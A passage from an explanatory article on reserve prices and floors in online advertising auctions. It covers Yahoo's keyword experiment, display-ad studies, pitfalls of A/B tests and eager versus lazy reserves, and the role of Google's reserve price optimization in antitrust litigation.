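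They inferred advertisers' values from past bids, as the first section described, then assumed that the values for each keyword were lognormal. This means that the logarithm of the value follows a normal curve, so two numbers describe the whole distribution. The rule for the best reserve price is the same as for a single item, regardless of the number of ad positions. According to Roughgarden, many keywords had an estimated best reserve of 30 or 40 cents.

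The experiment covered 461,648 keywords. A random 23,016 kept the old 10-cent reserve as a control group, and the other 438,632 got new reserves. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared how revenue changed in the two groups. A few popular keywords can bring in much of a search engine's revenue, so the estimate of the total effect is less precise than you would expect from the number of keywords.

Yahoo's managers were cautious and set each new reserve about halfway between 10 cents and the optimum estimated by the model. Revenue still rose substantially, by several percent according to Roughgarden. Roughgarden also reports that the gains were largest for valuable keywords with fewer than six bidders, as the theory predicts. Yahoo's president later named the new reserves as the main reason for the company's higher search revenue in the third quarter of 2008.

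The effect was positive for keywords with high estimated reserves and negative for those with low ones. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a keyword has one advertiser, whose value per click is exponentially distributed, so that the best reserve equals the average value, and Yahoo sets the reserve halfway between 10 cents and its estimate of the best reserve.

| Estimated best reserve | True best reserve | New reserve | Change in revenue |
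|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 40 cents | 25 cents | +72% |
| 40 cents | 33 cents | 25 cents | +59% |
| 12 cents | 12 cents | 11 cents | +1% |
| 12 cents | 5 cents | 11 cents | −10% |

An estimate that is 7 cents too high does little harm to the expensive keyword, because 10 cents was far too low for it. For the cheap keyword, 10 cents was already too high, and one more cent makes things worse. If the estimates were right, revenue from cheap keywords should have risen slightly or stayed about the same. A fall suggests errors in the estimates or something the model leaves out, such as advertisers who abandon a keyword when it becomes more expensive.

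The experiment is good evidence that 10 cents was too low for many keywords, but weaker evidence for the lognormal model. In the first row of the table, the halfway reserve captures about 80 percent of the possible gain, and a seller who just guessed that the best reserve was between 30 and 50 cents would have done about as well.

### Advertisers who need a minimum audience

Display advertisements are the banners and images on web pages. The owner of a page, called the *publisher*, can auction each *impression*, which is one showing of an advertisement to one visitor. In *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, Choi and Mela varied reserve prices at a major publisher and found that setting them raised revenue by 35 percent compared with having none.

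They also found evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions, because a campaign that reaches too few people is not worth running. The standard model cannot represent this because it treats each auction as a separate purchase.

Suppose an advertiser is the only bidder in second-price auctions for 1,000 impressions, and its values for them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it doesn't need a minimum number of impressions, it buys every one worth at least the reserve. The publisher's best reserve is then 0.5, which sells 500 impressions and earns 250. Now suppose the campaign is worthless to the advertiser unless it gets at least 600 impressions. At a reserve of 0.5, it buys 600, including some worth only 0.4, and the publisher earns 300. The best 600 impressions are worth 0.7 each on average, so the advertiser will buy them at any reserve up to 0.7. At 0.7, the publisher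 earns 420. Above that, the advertiser cancels the campaign and the publisher earns nothing.

In this example, the minimum raises the best reserve from 0.5 to 0.7, but it also makes revenue fall sharply if the reserve goes any higher. Old bid records might not reveal either effect. At a reserve of 0.3, the advertiser buys 700 impressions anyway, so the minimum does not affect its bids, and its record looks the same as if it had no minimum. Once the reserve is high enough for the minimum to matter, the advertiser bids more for some impressions than they are worth on their own, so a publisher who treats those bids as values will overestimate what the impressions are worth. The publisher has to try different reserves to learn how advertisers respond.

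Choi and Mela built a model of bidding with a minimum number of impressions, used their experiment to estimate how demand depends on the reserve, and computed the best reserves. Accounting for the minimum raised revenue by nine percentage points over a solution that ignored it. In a second field experiment, revenue tended to be highest near the reserves the model had predicted. This checks the model more directly than Yahoo's halfway reserves could, because a test of several reserves can show where revenue peaks.

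### Floors in first-price auctions

Between 2018 and 2020, most of the largest advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions. A floor works differently in a first-price auction because it changes what buyers bid. Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues, who designed the floors for Yahoo's own pages, give an example in *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (2023). A buyer values an impression at $3 and bids $2. If the floor is $2.50, that bid loses, and the buyer does better to bid $2.50. The exchange sends buyers the floor along with the details of the impression, so they can adjust before they bid.

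A floor can raise even bids that were already above it. Take the two bidders from the first section, whose values are uniform on [0,1]. With no floor, each bids half their value. With a floor of r, a bidder whose value v is at least r bids

v/2 + r²/(2v)

in equilibrium. If the floor is 0.5, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.625 instead of 0.5, because rivals with values just below 1 have raised their bids too.

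Yahoo's system predicts revenue from the distribution of bids at each possible floor, without working back to values. It chooses floors to maximize the sum of two amounts:

- the average revenue from winning bids that meet the floor
- the probability that every bid falls below the floor, multiplied by what the impression would then earn on another exchange

A higher floor is less risky when an unsold impression can earn money elsewhere. Suppose there is one buyer, who accepts any price up to their value, and that value is drawn uniformly from [0,1]. The best price is 0.5 if an unsold impression earns nothing and 0.6 if it earns 0.2 elsewhere.

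Large buyers' contracts forbid exchanges from computing floors from the same day's bids, and require the same floor for all buyers of the same type. Yahoo distinguishes two types: buyers who bid directly for advertisers, and other exchanges that pass the impression on to their own bidders. Because buyers of the same type must face the same floor, Yahoo cannot give each buyer the individual handicap that Myerson's auction calls for. The ban on same-day data also prevents the floors from adjusting to a sudden morning drop in demand until the next day.

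Yahoo introduced the system for display advertising on its North American sites in June 2021 and for video advertising in October 2022. The system replaced floors that staff had set by hand without considering how buyers would adjust their bids. Alcobendas and colleagues estimate that it added 1.3 percent to annual display revenue and 2.5 percent to video revenue.

Because the system never estimates values, it doesn't need the equilibrium assumptions that Ostrovsky and Schwarz needed. But it relies on buyers' software responding to floors as it did in the past. If buyers change that software, the distribution of bids can shift even though nobody's values have changed.

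### Why live tests can mislead

Companies usually test a new reserve price with an *A/B test*, in which they apply it to a random share of auctions and compare the revenue from those auctions with revenue from the rest. Randomization should make the two groups similar at the start, but three problems can still distort the result.

**Bidders adapt after the test**, so the measured effect of a reserve can depend on when the company measures it. With the two uniform bidders, a reserve of 0.5 in a second-price auction immediately raises revenue by 25 percent, but some of that gain disappears if the bidders later learn to bid below their values to lower future reserves. In a first-price auction, an early test can instead understate the gain. If both bidders keep bidding half their value when the floor rises to 0.5, neither bid reaches the floor and revenue falls to zero. Once they have fully adjusted,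 revenue is 25 percent higher than it was before the floor rose.

*A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) distinguishes short-term studies, which measure the immediate benefit of a reserve, from long-term studies, which aim to capture strategic responses. It covers only the short-term kind. The trade publication PPC Land reports that advertising buyers did respond strategically, shading their bids even in second-price auctions when exchanges began raising floors dynamically and setting different floors for different buyers.

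**Advertisers' budgets can distort a test that splits auctions into two halves.** Suppose an advertiser spends a fixed budget of $100 a day, normally $50 in each half. A company raises the reserve price in one half, and the advertiser now spends $60 there and has only $40 left for the other. Revenue is 50 percent higher in the half with the new reserve, but the company still earns $100 in total. A minimum number of impressions can also distort the comparison, because an advertiser who loses impressions in one half may bid more in the other.

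Yahoo assigned whole keywords to each group, but this does not solve this problem if the same advertisers bid on keywords in both groups. Assigning whole advertisers keeps each advertiser's budget in one group, but advertisers with and without the new reserve then compete in the same auctions.

**Personal reserves affect rivals.** A seller who gives bidders different reserves can use *lazy* ones, as Kanoria and Nazerzadeh do, and check only the highest bidder's reserve. With *eager* reserves, the seller removes everyone below their own reserve before choosing a winner. Paes Leme and colleagues illustrate the difference with three bidders, A, B and C, who bid 7, 5 and 3:

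| Reserves for A, B and C | Lazy | Eager |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1 and 2 | No sale | B wins and pays 3 |
| 2, 6 and 1 | A wins and pays 5 | A wins and pays 3 |

Eager reserves can save a sale when the highest bidder bids below their reserve, but they can also remove the rival who would have set the price. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that the best eager and best lazy reserves earn within a factor of two of each other, even when bids are correlated. If bidders are independent or interchangeable, the best eager reserves earn at least as much as the best lazy ones. In simulations on real bid data, even eager reserves that were not optimal earned more than lazy ones. But a seller can quickly compute the best lazy reserves from past bids, while finding the best eager ones is NP-hard.

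Eager reserves are also harder to test. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that a naive A/B test of them always shows a drop in revenue, even if the reserves are right. The two uniform bidders show how this can happen. The correct reserve for each is 0.5, and a cautious seller tries it on one of them first:

| Who faces a reserve of 0.5 | Lazy | Eager |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bidder | 0.333 | 0.333 |
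| One bidder | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| Both bidders | 0.417 | 0.417 |

With eager reserves, the seller removes the first bidder half the time, and the other bidder then gets the item for free. The test shows a 12.5 percent loss, so the seller abandons a change that would have raised revenue by 25 percent. With lazy reserves, the first bidder's bid still sets the other's price, and the test shows half of the full gain.

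The seller could instead apply both reserves together in randomly chosen auctions. That removes this error but brings back the problem of shared budgets. The seller might get a better comparison by assigning whole markets with few advertisers in common, such as different countries. However, this leaves far fewer units to compare, and the markets may differ in other ways.

### What company figures leave out

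In May 2016, Google told publishers about a similar system for its exchange, which then ran second-price auctions. Bellack (2016), a Google product director, wrote in *Smarter optimizations to support a healthier programmatic market* that the winning bid was often more than 50 percent above the price paid. Publishers were trying to capture the difference with floors they calculated by hand. Google's "optimized pricing" calculated floors automatically from historical data, using the ad's position, the visitor's device and the type of audience. Google had applied it to about 15 percent of transactions, and Bellack reported a revenue gain of over 5 percent for publishers.

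The announcement does not give the length of the experiments, their margin of error or the effect on buyers. The gains that sellers and researchers report are also hard to compare, because each has a different starting point:

| Test | Compared with | Revenue gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Mela, display | No reserve | 35% |
| Ostrovsky and Schwarz, search | 10 cents for every keyword | Several percent |
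| Bellack, display | Auctions without optimized pricing | Over 5% |
| Alcobendas and colleagues, display | Floors set by hand | 1.3% |
| Alcobendas and colleagues, video | Floors set by hand | 2.5% |

Choi and Mela's 35 percent is the gain from having a reserve price at all, while Yahoo's 1.3 percent is the gain from choosing reserve prices better, so the smaller number does not mean that Yahoo's method is worse.

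Revenue is also a poor measure of how bidders fare. With the two uniform bidders, a reserve of 0.5 raises the seller's revenue by 25 percent and cuts the bidders' combined gain in half, from 0.333 to 0.167. The total value that the auction creates falls by an eighth, because some items go unsold. An advertiser whose gain has halved may move its budget to another website, and a test that ends after a few weeks may miss this.

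A rise in revenue also does not show that bidders have no reason to lie. An auction that rewards misreporting can earn the seller more while bidders have not yet found the profitable lies. To detect those lies, the seller would need a measure such as ex post regret. A company that has only bids cannot calculate this without assuming the bids are honest or inferring values from them.

An average gain over a year also doesn't show how well the learned floors work when the market shifts. A company could test this by dividing auctions into three groups: one with the original floors, one with the first version of the learned floors, and one with learned floors that it retrains regularly. If the second group's advantage over the first faded while the third group's did not, that would indicate that the market had shifted and that retraining had helped. With only two groups, the company could not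 separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of fresh data.

### Google's floors in court

Court papers call Google's system *Reserve Price Optimization*, or RPO. It has come up in several antitrust cases about Google's ad exchange, AdX, and its ad server, DFP, which publishers use to decide which advertisement to show.

Bellack's announcement disclosed that Google's floors came from historical data and that buyers would see the floor for each impression before bidding. It did not disclose whether a buyer's own past bids could raise that buyer's future floors. A group of states led by Texas has alleged that they could, and that Google at first concealed the program.

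Honest bidding can remain the best strategy if a buyer's price floor depends only on other buyers' bids, as in Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's design. A buyer who does not know that their own bids help set their floor may bid honestly and so raise their own future prices.

Publishers complained that they could not see how the system worked either. The Department of Justice's *Government Plaintiffs' Rebuttal* (2025), a set of slides for closing arguments, places RPO in DFP's "final auction logic", the code that determines which advertisement wins. The slides quote Grant Whitmore, a publishing executive, who testified that publishers learn which bid won but not why. Matthew Wheatland, a witness from the Daily Mail, testified that open code might let publishers switch off features that set floors. The slides present the government's case, not the court's findings.

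OpenX, a rival exchange, alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that Google's buying tools shifted spending away from rival exchanges through a program called Project Poirot. OpenX argues that Poirot spared AdX even though AdX was using RPO.

The courts' findings concern other practices. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. In October 2025, a New York judge ruled on how far Google was bound by those findings, in the opinion *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (Castel, 2025). Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, lists what Google can no longer dispute there. Google unlawfully tied its ad server to its exchange, and it protected its monopoly through four other practices:

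- *First Look*, which let AdX buy an impression before other exchanges could bid
- *Last Look*, which let AdX bid after seeing the best rival bid
- *Dynamic Revenue Share*, which varied Google's commission from one auction to the next
- *Unified Pricing Rules*, which stopped publishers from setting different floors for different buyers

RPO is not on the list, so plaintiffs cannot rely on this ruling to show that it was illegal. For the practices on the list, they still have to prove that they were harmed and by how much.

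Google introduced the pricing rules in 2019, when it moved to first-price auctions. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising business but accepted most of the proposed restrictions on its conduct. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google must drop the pricing rules and that publishers will again be able to set different floors for individual bidders. Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The restrictions will last six years rather than the fifteen the plaintiffs wanted (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*).

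The details are not final. On October 2, Google and the government filed a joint draft of the judgment with their versions of the disputed passages side by side. They still disagreed about deadlines, access to data and how soon the changes should apply outside the United States. Brinkema had not signed the draft by October 6, when *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) described it. The draft covers display advertising on the open web and excludes search, mobile apps and streaming video.

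The ruling concerns which floors publishers may choose, and does not require them to set different floors for different bidders. A publisher who does can charge strong bidders more, as Myerson's theory recommends, but must estimate each bidder's demand from fewer bids. Each bidder also has a stronger reason to appear to have low values. Large buyers may resist, as they have at Yahoo, by insisting on contracts that give every buyer of the same type the same floor.
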